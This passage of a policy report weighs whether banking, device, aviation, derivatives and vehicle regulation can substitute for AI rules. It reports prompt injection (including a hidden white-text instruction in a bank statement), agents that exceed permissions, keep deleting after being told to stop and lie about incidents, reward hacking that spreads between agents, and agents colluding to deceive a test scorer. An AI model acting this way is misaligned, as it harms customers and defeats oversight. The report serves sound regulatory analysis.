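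Bank validators, device reviewers and aviation engineers all begin with a product's intended use, which they need to know to choose tests. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts diagnostic AI, which makers validate for a narrow task, with language models, whose reliability may vary between clinical settings. A firm can still assign a language model a narrow task, and the OCC's framework for examiners starts from that idea, but the model keeps its other abilities. For example, a bank's chat agent may well give tax advice to a customer who asks for it, even though nobody has tested the agent on that task.

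Version control protects a firm only if the same version keeps behaving the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Vaid later gave some of them a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The difference came from what the agents had read, which a bank's change log would not normally record.

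Validators can count how often a model is wrong about loan defaults or brain bleeds. But a question such as "Should I pay off my card or my car loan first?" may have several good answers and many bad ones, and experts will disagree about some of them, so paying people to grade a sample of answers will not settle every case.

An autopilot moves the controls itself, so aviation never fully relied on the assumption that software waits for a person to act. But engineers decide in advance which commands an autopilot can give. An AI agent plans its own work using whatever tools it can reach, and its designers may not have thought of the combination of steps it chooses.

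Supervisors work as if failures at different firms were independent. Examiners visit one bank at a time, and device reviewers read one product's file at a time. If twenty firms build on one supplier's model, all twenty reviews may miss the same flaw.

### Fabricated output

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from what is likely to follow the text so far. It can produce a false sentence in the same way as a true one, and both read equally well. Giving the model documents helps, but it may still cite one that does not support its answer.

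In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant fabrications, though they often described these as mild. In one case AMIE had assumed the patient's sex, and in another it reported a feature of a heart scan that the record did not explicitly mention. AMIE would correct itself when a cardiologist asked about the error, but a doctor has to suspect an error before asking about it.

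Citations are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and links each answer to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, they report that physicians judged only 60.6% of the cited sources to support the answer. For about one question in five, none did. The sources were real, so a reviewer who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

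The nearest older control is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. But if an AI invents a sentence in its summary of a loan file, no later event will reveal the error unless a customer complains or someone rereads the original file.

### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in the material. For example, a loan applicant could add a line in white type to a bank statement, instructing the language model that summarizes it for the loan model to describe the income as steady. The loan officer would see an ordinary statement, and the loan model would receive an ordinary-looking summary. A validator who tested the loan model with extreme incomes would not detect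 this attack.

Public contests give some idea of how often attacks on models succeed. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) worked. In a November 2026 contest reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts worked, ranging from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. The two contests used different models and tasks, so their results do not show whether defences have improved. Gray Swan's contests collect both direct requests for forbidden help and hidden instructions.

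Even the lowest of these rates is high for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary traffic is safer than this because most customers are less skilled and persistent than the contestants, but the same can't be assumed of a fraud ring.

Prompt injection also occurs outside contests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing the files on a user's computer. Prompt injection played a part in 21 of them. The injected instructions were in project files, bug reports and web pages, and some led agents to leak passwords or similar secrets.

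The older rules come closest to addressing prompt injection when they require device and aircraft makers to consider cybersecurity. Those rules mostly treat an attack as a break-in through a flaw that the maker can repair. Prompt injection requires no break-in, because the malicious instructions can be in a document that the system is supposed to receive, such as a loan applicant's bank statement. A supplier also cannot simply remove the weakness, since the model is useful because it follows written instructions. A firm can usually do more by limiting the damage that the model could cause if it followed malicious ones.

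### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent can exceed its permissions without any attacker, because a step its owner would have refused may look like the shortest way to its goal. Written instructions do not reliably prevent this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

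Zhong and colleagues classed 207 of their 290 reports of such failures as confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and lied about the event in 11%.

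Software limits often failed too. In 77 of the 290 reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to ordinary system commands. An agent that could not open a file with its own reading tool could display it with a standard command. A bank that sets a $50 refund limit should therefore enforce it in the payment system, which every refund must go through, rather than in the chat program.

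Public reports can't show how common these failures are, because nobody counts the sessions that go well. They may also exaggerate how serious the typical failure is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. Despite its title, it rates about 79% of them in the two mildest classes and 3.4% in the most severe.

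Controlled tests allow a fairer comparison of models. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
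|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. They come from scenarios that gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so they don't predict how often an agent would misbehave at a bank. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger than any plausible margin of error. The two Opus models also differ enough that a firm that had tested Claude Opus 5 would have known little about its successor, even though this update seems to have been an improvement. A good score here also doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test.

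None of the three regimes requires a firm to obtain a figure like this before it uses an agent. If one did, its supervisors would need to watch for agents that cheat on the test. NIST, the American standards agency, has found agents solving test tasks with information they were not supposed to have. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also counts actions that break a test's rules. It had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A bank that validated an agent by its test score alone could judge the agent competent when it had only found the answers.

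The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the state attorneys general cited to Congress, also began with a test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported unauthorised online actions during a British safety evaluation. All these agents were being tested rather than serving customers, but their developers presumably understood them better than a typical bank would.

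The best older equivalent is aviation's hazard analysis, which requires engineers to ask what would happen if a function acted when it should not. That question suits agents well, as long as engineers do not underestimate the consequences, as Boeing did with MCAS. It is harder to answer in practice for an agent with access to email, files and payments, because the agent can take thousands of different actions where MCAS could take only one.

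### One supplier, many firms

Suppose twenty banks each build their own customer-service model, and each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all twenty banks fail together is almost zero. If all twenty use the same model, that chance is 1%. In both cases each bank has a 1% risk and the expected number of failing banks is 0.2, so an examiner who looks at one bank sees no difference. But customers could not escape a shared fault by switching to another of the twenty banks.

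A fault at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 20 October 2025 disrupted services at many firms at once, including several British banks, the payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. AI did not cause it, and there seems to be no well-documented case yet of one model's errors harming customers at many banks. An outage is also the easier kind of shared failure to handle, because everyone notices it. If a model used by several banks started giving customers the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, it would keep running, and each bank might treat the complaints as its own isolated mistakes.

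Agents may also pass failures to one another. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the bad work did not fully stop cheating from spreading, since 34% of agents that could see a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer still cheated. These were experimental teams on set tasks, and agents at rival banks do not normally share their work. But if one firm's purchasing agent deals with another's sales agent, neither firm's regulator is likely to examine the exchange.

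The April guidance from the OCC and the other bank regulators covers shared failures only within one bank. These regulators can also examine many of banks' suppliers, and European financial supervisors can oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical, so both can reach the company that supplies a faulty model. But legislators wrote these powers mainly to deal with outages and security problems, and a supplier's service can stay available all year while its model gives bad answers. Recalls and grounding orders also work across firms, but only after somebody has traced the fault to a common product. That would be hard if ten device makers had built differently named products on one language model.

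### How well people catch AI mistakes

Regulators who cannot verify a system's output usually have a person check it. A radiologist reads the scans that the software did not flag, a pilot can overrule the altitude advice, and a bank employee approves the larger refunds. How well this works depends on how often the person notices that the machine is wrong, and recent experiments give mixed results.

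Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistance corrected 110 wrong answers but led physicians to abandon 23 right ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that citations will make human review more reliable.

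Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors offered recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

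Experience helps radiologists somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The test was harsh, because the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. No hospital would keep a product that was wrong so often, but users of a more reliable one may be less alert.

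People who supervise agents have a different task because they must judge an action before it happens. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead, including 133 that participants had personally approved. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more, but on these figures they still let through roughly two in five. The stakes were imaginary, and people might take more care with their own money. Even so, user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 real reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

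Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court filings with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and did better than people working alone. The cardiologists who oversaw AMIE also identified most of its fabrications. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations (0.2%).

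The 0.2% harm rate is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 2% of observations, one in ten of its errors misled a pathologist; if it was wrong in 0.4%, half did. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product can reasonably look at the overall rate, but a regulator who counts the pathologist as a safeguard needs to know what share of the AI's errors the pathologist catches. None of the three regimes routinely measures this, though aviation comes closest with its simulator tests. Banks and hospitals could do so as the Pakistani trial suggests, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

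### Legal authority and a way to detect failures

Defenders of the older regimes can answer that general duties already cover all of these failures. A bank has to operate safely whatever software it uses, a doctor owes patients reasonable care, and an airline may not fly an unsafe aircraft. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing risk management expectations and the rules on what banks do with AI output still apply, even though the April guidance excludes generative AI. A false statement about a fee can also break consumer law, whether an employee or a language model made it.

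These AI systems are already subject to general legal duties. Those duties also cover failures that nobody has thought of yet, which an AI law limited to a list of specific dangers would miss.

But regulators can have the power to act on a failure without having a procedure that would find it. Suppose the bank's agent has given 3,000 customers the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. An examiner who knew this would have ample legal grounds to intervene, but would not learn of it from the validation cycle, because the agent made no forecast, its refunds stayed within their limits, and the customers believed what they read. Similarly, when a busy doctor signs a medical report that contains a fabricated finding, the duty of care applies from the start but has no effect until somebody discovers the error.

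General duties could still lead firms to build their own procedures if they fear liability enough. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, describes bankers as having to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the base must have been very low. Large banks with good lawyers will probably respond to the threat of lawsuits, but a small bank may not know what to look for beyond the questions in the OCC's framework.

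A workable procedure can be simple, at least for agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the collection effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. Bank examiners already have the authority to ask for such logs, but neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework requires banks to keep them or to have anyone read them.

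## How equivalence can be tested and when acceptance should lapse

A legislature that accepts an older regime in place of AI rules needs someone to check that the regime provides equivalent oversight, and to check again when the regime changes. AI regulators have little experience with either check. Financial regulators have more, because without a finding of equivalence, a dealer in Frankfurt that trades derivatives with Americans would have to follow two sets of rules on the same subject.

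### How the CFTC compares foreign rules

Two American agencies grant substituted compliance to foreign derivatives dealers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most swaps, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those based on single securities or small groups of them. Both compare outcomes, so a foreign rule may use a different method if it achieves much the same result. For example, the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) lets certain dealers in France and Germany follow EU rules on capital (the funds that absorb a firm's losses) and financial reporting instead of the American ones.

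The CFTC's acceptance of EU rules is narrow in scope. Three trade associations applied for it in September 2021, when four dealers stood to benefit. The CFTC examined the EU rules for banks and the largest investment firms, and how France and Germany had put them into national law. A dealer in another EU country would have to apply separately. One of the four, Goldman Sachs Paris, became ineligible during the process because from March 2024 it had to follow a different EU regime, meant for smaller investment firms. The CFTC had not compared that regime with its own, though it had found nothing wrong with it.

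The CFTC asked whether the EU rules had similar objectives and results to its own, and whether European authorities could supervise dealers and enforce the rules. It could also consider other matters, such as whether the authorities had agreed to cooperate. It compared how each regime calculates minimum capital, which funds count towards it and what a dealer in trouble must tell its regulator. It published a proposed comparison in June 2023 and took comments before deciding a year later. A dealer may rely on the foreign rules only if it is legally bound by them.

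The order has 26 conditions, some of which fill gaps that the CFTC found in the European rules. A dealer must tell the CFTC within two business days if its capital above the minimum falls by 30% or more, and within 24 hours if it fails to keep its books up to date. It also sends the CFTC monthly and annual financial reports, so the agency does not have to wait for European authorities to report problems. If a dealer breaks the EU rules, the CFTC can take action for a breach of the American ones, even if no European authority has found a violation.

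The dealers must also report material changes to the EU rules or to European supervision, including proposed ones. Such a change doesn't end the acceptance automatically, and the order has no expiry date, so the CFTC would have to decide whether to amend or revoke it. The SEC's rule expressly allows the agency to modify or withdraw a decision after public notice and comment.

This method is careful but slow. The decision took two years and nine months and covered three firms. The comparison was also easier than one with an AI law would be, because both sides regulate capital to keep dealers from failing. Model risk management and a law against algorithmic discrimination have different aims, so a comparison of them could fail on objectives before anyone examined the details.

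### How the EU let Swiss equivalence expire

An equivalence decision can also end for reasons unrelated to the rules. In December 2017 the European Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent to EU ones, which allowed EU investment firms to keep trading Swiss shares there. It limited the decision to one year and linked renewal to progress on a wider treaty between the EU and Switzerland. It extended the decision once, by six months, then let it expire on 30 June 2019 because the treaty talks had stalled, without claiming that Swiss supervision had got worse.

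Switzerland was prepared and stopped EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. Under the EU's rule, this allowed EU firms to keep trading them in Zurich. The damage was therefore small, but it might be greater for a firm with no government to defend it. An expiry date forces a regulator to review its acceptance, but it also gives the regulator leverage in unrelated disputes. A legislature that wants only the review could require the regulator to publish a comparison of the rules before letting an acceptance lapse.

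### A Colorado bank under the same test

No court or regulator decided whether any bank guidance was "substantially equivalent" to Colorado's 2024 act, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis. The table compares the act's main duties for a bank using its own credit model with the 2011 and 2026 guidance on model risk management (Federal Reserve letters SR 11-7 and SR 26-2). The last column shows what other federal rules and guidance provided when the act passed in May 2024.

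| Duty under the 2024 act | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance | Other federal rules, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme to find and reduce discrimination | Partly: a programme for model errors | Partly: the same, in less detail | Partly: fair-lending guidance |
| Impact assessment yearly and after substantial changes | Partly: yearly review of each model | Partly: validation at no set interval | No |
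| Yearly check for discrimination, plus the audits and mitigation in the bank clause | No | No | Partly: fair-lending guidance and examinations |
| Notice before the decision | No | No | No |
| Reasons for a refusal, including the AI's part and the data used | No | No | Partly: reasons, but not the AI's part |
| Chance to correct data | No | No | Partly: errors in credit reports |
| Appeal, with human review if feasible | No | No | No |
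| Public statement on the high-risk systems in use | No: the inventory is internal | No: the inventory is internal | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | No | No | No |
| Documents for the attorney general on request | No | No | No |
| Records for three years | Partly: no set period | Partly: no set period | Partly: 25 months for credit applications |

In a line-by-line comparison, neither version comes close to equivalence. Each partly covers three of the eleven duties and fully covers none. Adding the other federal rules brings the total to six, all only partly covered. The remaining five concern what the applicant, the public or the attorney general learns, and whether the applicant can appeal. Bank supervision does little on these points because it mostly takes place between the bank and its examiner.

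A court might have compared outcomes instead, as the CFTC does, since "substantially equivalent" does not mean identical. The bank's best argument would then have been that federal supervision already prevented discrimination, and its best evidence would have been the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which is much older than the model risk guidance. *Credit Scoring Models* told banks to make sure their scoring models complied with fair-lending rules and to avoid variables that had little influence on the score but put a protected group at a significant disadvantage. Examiners would look closely at overrides, for example by comparing people whom staff had approved despite a low score with minority applicants who had been refused with similar scores.

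Even this fell short of Colorado's duties. The OCC would accept a variable without further scrutiny if it was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness. This tested variables one at a time, but a machine-learning model can produce a disparity by combining variables that each pass. Examiners also had the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), whose appendix on automated underwriting covered refusal notices and the disparate impact of scoring algorithms. In mid-2024 a bank could therefore point to federal guidance on algorithmic discrimination, but not to a duty to check for it every year.

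Much of that guidance was gone before the act was due to take effect. In July 2025 the OCC removed the references to disparate impact from its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). In April 2026 it withdrew the 1997 guidance along with the 2011 text. The model risk rows in the table hardly change between the two versions, so a lawyer who compared only the model risk documents would have missed most of the support the bank's argument had lost.

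The 2026 model risk guidance changed the definition of model risk in a way that matters here. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, a phrase a bank could have stretched to cover harm to applicants. The new definition covers only adverse *financial* consequences.

The loss of enforceability also weakened the bank's case. Colorado's clause referred to "guidance or regulations" that "impose requirements". Guidance rarely imposes requirements in the strict sense, but courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. Before April 2026, a bank could therefore have argued that the legislature meant guidance that banks treat as binding. That argument was never strong, because regulators had adopted rules in 2021 under which guidance does not have the force of law. It became much harder to make once the OCC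 and the other agencies said that the guidance set no enforceable standards. Under the CFTC's approach, the guidance would not qualify at all, since no bank is legally bound to follow it.

Colorado also required examination by a "prudential regulator", a term it left undefined. The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but lawyers don't normally call the CFPB a prudential regulator. The bank with $200 billion in assets from the earlier example might therefore have been unable to count the federal rule that requires lenders to give refused applicants their reasons.

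Before 2025, a bank had a respectable argument on discrimination but probably could not have met the test, and by the end of April 2026 it had almost no argument left.

Colorado could have got a more useful answer by using the CFTC's method. The attorney general could have accepted the bank's validation reports as part of the impact assessment and kept the notices, the appeal, the bias check and the report on discrimination as conditions. This would have saved the bank much less work than deeming it in "full compliance" with the whole act, but the bank would have been spared only the work it was doing twice.

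### When the reference regime shrinks

Colorado's bank clause had a safeguard because it depended on equivalence. When the federal guidance shrank, a bank that had qualified would have stopped qualifying. But nobody was responsible for telling the bank, the attorney general or the public that this had happened.

Clauses without an equivalence condition have no safeguard against the older regime being weakened. If Colorado's insurance commissioner had repealed every rule under the insurance-algorithm statute, insurers would still have complied with the 2024 act. In Texas, a bank qualifies more easily if banking law requires less of it.

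A similar problem arises when a legislature refers to the current version of another body's document. A Colorado firm that had found and corrected a violation could defend itself partly by showing that it followed an international standard and the "latest version" of the federal AI risk framework. If the federal agency had published a much weaker framework, the defence would have become easier to use without any vote in Colorado.

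A regime can also become less demanding while its text stays the same. In 2025, while the 2011 guidance was still in force, the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate models every year. The OCC may have been right about what the guidance meant, but a state that had expected yearly validation would not have learned of this by watching for amendments.

### Remedies and what they cost

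The simplest protection is to grant relief for one obligation at a time, which limits the damage if a comparison is wrong. The CFTC has also done this. The firms behind its *Comparability Determination for Japan* asked it to compare rules on three subjects: the chief compliance officer, risk management and record-keeping. This approach takes more work because each duty needs a separate comparison, and firms end up with relief from some obligations but not others.

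A legislature could instead refer to the older rules as they stood on a fixed date. A Colorado bank relying on the guidance of May 2024 would then have had to keep following it after the federal agencies withdrew it. This prevents the standard from being weakened unnoticed, and it suits states whose courts don't let the legislature adopt another body's future rules in advance. But the fixed text becomes outdated, and later improvements to the rules don't count. Worse, federal examiners would no longer check whether banks followed the withdrawn guidance, and their checks were the main reason for accepting bank supervision.

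Automatic lapse deals with that problem by ending the relief when the reference regime changes. A workable trigger would cover any withdrawal, narrower scope or loss of enforceability, including a published decision to stop examining for a particular practice. If every change counted, a corrected footnote could put hundreds of banks in breach overnight, while a trigger limited to formal amendments would miss the OCC's 2025 advice to community banks. Existing systems could keep the relief for a limited time while the authority decides whether to renew it. The CFTC gave dealers 180 days to meet three of its new conditions, which seems a reasonable period for banks too. New systems don't need a grace period because the bank does not yet rely on them.

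Someone still has to notice the change, so the CFTC requires the firms that benefit from the relief to report it. These firms follow their own regulator closely and have lawyers who read its proposals. A firm would rather not report a change that may end its relief, but regulatory changes are public and would be hard to hide.

Published comparisons would let outsiders contest a finding of equivalence before firms rely on it. The CFTC's example suggests that preparing them could take years, and a small state office might never finish. A legislature could reduce the work by having one agency compare the rules once for the whole sector, as California does for incident reports. It could also set a deadline after which the AI duties apply if the agency has not decided, so that firms don't stay exempt indefinitely because of delay.

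Sharing data with the AI authority is harder in banking because examination findings are confidential. The authority could avoid this problem by getting the underlying documents directly from the bank. Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general demand a firm's impact assessments and exempted them from the state's open-records law. A bank deemed in "full compliance" with the whole act would presumably have been exempt from that demand. Requiring compliant banks to provide such documents would add little to their burden, but the authority would need staff who can understand the validation reports it collects.

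### Crash reports for automated vehicles

A regulator can also add an AI-specific incident report to an older regime, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did for cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards and can order recalls. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency previously had few timely sources of information about crashes of automated vehicles, and these varied between manufacturers. In 2021 it used its existing legal powers to require crash reports.

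The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watch. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash was serious, for example if somebody died or went to hospital, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian. The company does not have to decide whether the system was to blame. It must report the crash even if it learned of it only from a lawsuit or news story and has not verified it.

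A carmaker can often tell from the vehicle's data whether driver assistance was on. Reporting based on that avoids the main weakness of medical device reporting, where someone must first suspect that the device contributed to the harm.

The reports have led to action. In its first data release, in June 2022, NHTSA counted 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The robotaxi company Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The reporting duty allowed NHTSA to punish this concealment without first proving a defect.

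The data still can't show which system is safest. NHTSA does not collect the distance each company's vehicles travel. If one company reports 100 crashes in 500 million miles and another reports 20 in 20 million, the second has five times the crash rate but looks safer by total crashes. Companies whose cars send back detailed data also learn of and report more crashes than companies that rely on owners to tell them. Some companies have misclassified their systems. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the crash narrative and software version confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an update caused a problem.

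The agency eased the duty in 2025. Companies previously had one day to report the most urgent crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025), and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to file a report for a month with nothing to report, and two companies need not report the same crash unless they have different information. These changes seem sensible. It is more doubtful whether the agency should have stopped counting driver-assistance crashes merely because the car was towed. Such crashes injure few people, but they could reveal a fault before it kills someone.

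The reporting duty can itself lapse. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, describes a plan to make the duty permanent. The amended order, issued in April 2025, runs for three years, so the duty will end in 2028 unless NHTSA renews the order or adopts a permanent rule.

A bank regulator could copy the basic design for AI agents by requiring banks to report any serious loss to a customer that occurred shortly after an agent acted on the account, whether or not the bank thought the agent was at fault. For credit models, a yearly count of applications and approvals by group would be more informative than incident reports, because an unfair refusal looks like any other refusal and the bank may never learn that it was unfair. The count would also include the totals that NHTSA lacks.

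### The case against a second regulator

Every remedy that keeps an AI authority involved leaves firms answering to two regulators, whose demands can conflict. Colorado's 2024 act would have encouraged a bank to replace a variable that disadvantaged one group. But the OCC had warned in its 1997 guidance that it would look closely at any bank that replaced a variable a scoring vendor had found predictive. A bank could probably have satisfied both by documenting its reasons, but a cautious compliance officer might have decided it was safest to leave the model unchanged, leaving applicants no better off.

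Two regulators may also each assume that the other is checking. If a biased model then harms thousands of people, each can say the other was mainly responsible. Deemed compliance does not remove this danger. The attorney general stops checking because bank examiners are supposed to check, but the examiners' handbook may no longer tell them to. Naming one authority as responsible helps only if that authority has a duty to check for the specific harm.

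Duplicate paperwork also takes time from people who could be testing models. NHTSA's experience partly supports the critics here, since for four years the agency required monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) summarises the agency's estimates, which are among the few public figures on what an added duty costs. The agency expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, at roughly two hours each. The total labour cost would be $2.4 million a year, or about $250 a report and $22,000 a company. The estimated time is 19,208 hours a year, 39% less than the 31,319 hours estimated under the previous version of the order.

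The regulator made these estimates itself, and they leave out the cost of the equipment that records the data. Some of the fall may also come from different assumptions about the number of crashes. The estimates are not fairly comparable with the €600,000 that European industry forecast for a smaller device maker, because that figure covers a whole second law and NHTSA's covers one report. Even so, they suggest that a regulator can cut a good deal of paperwork and still hear about deaths and serious injuries.

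Derivatives dealers' efforts to avoid following two sets of rules are indirect evidence that duplication is expensive. Their trade associations pursued the European application for almost three years, and the dealers now accept 26 conditions in return for relief from only part of the American rules. Legislators writing AI rules could ask for better evidence. A bank that wants relief could list the tests and documents that both regimes require, with the hours each takes, and the legislature could then waive the duplicates and keep its other requirements.
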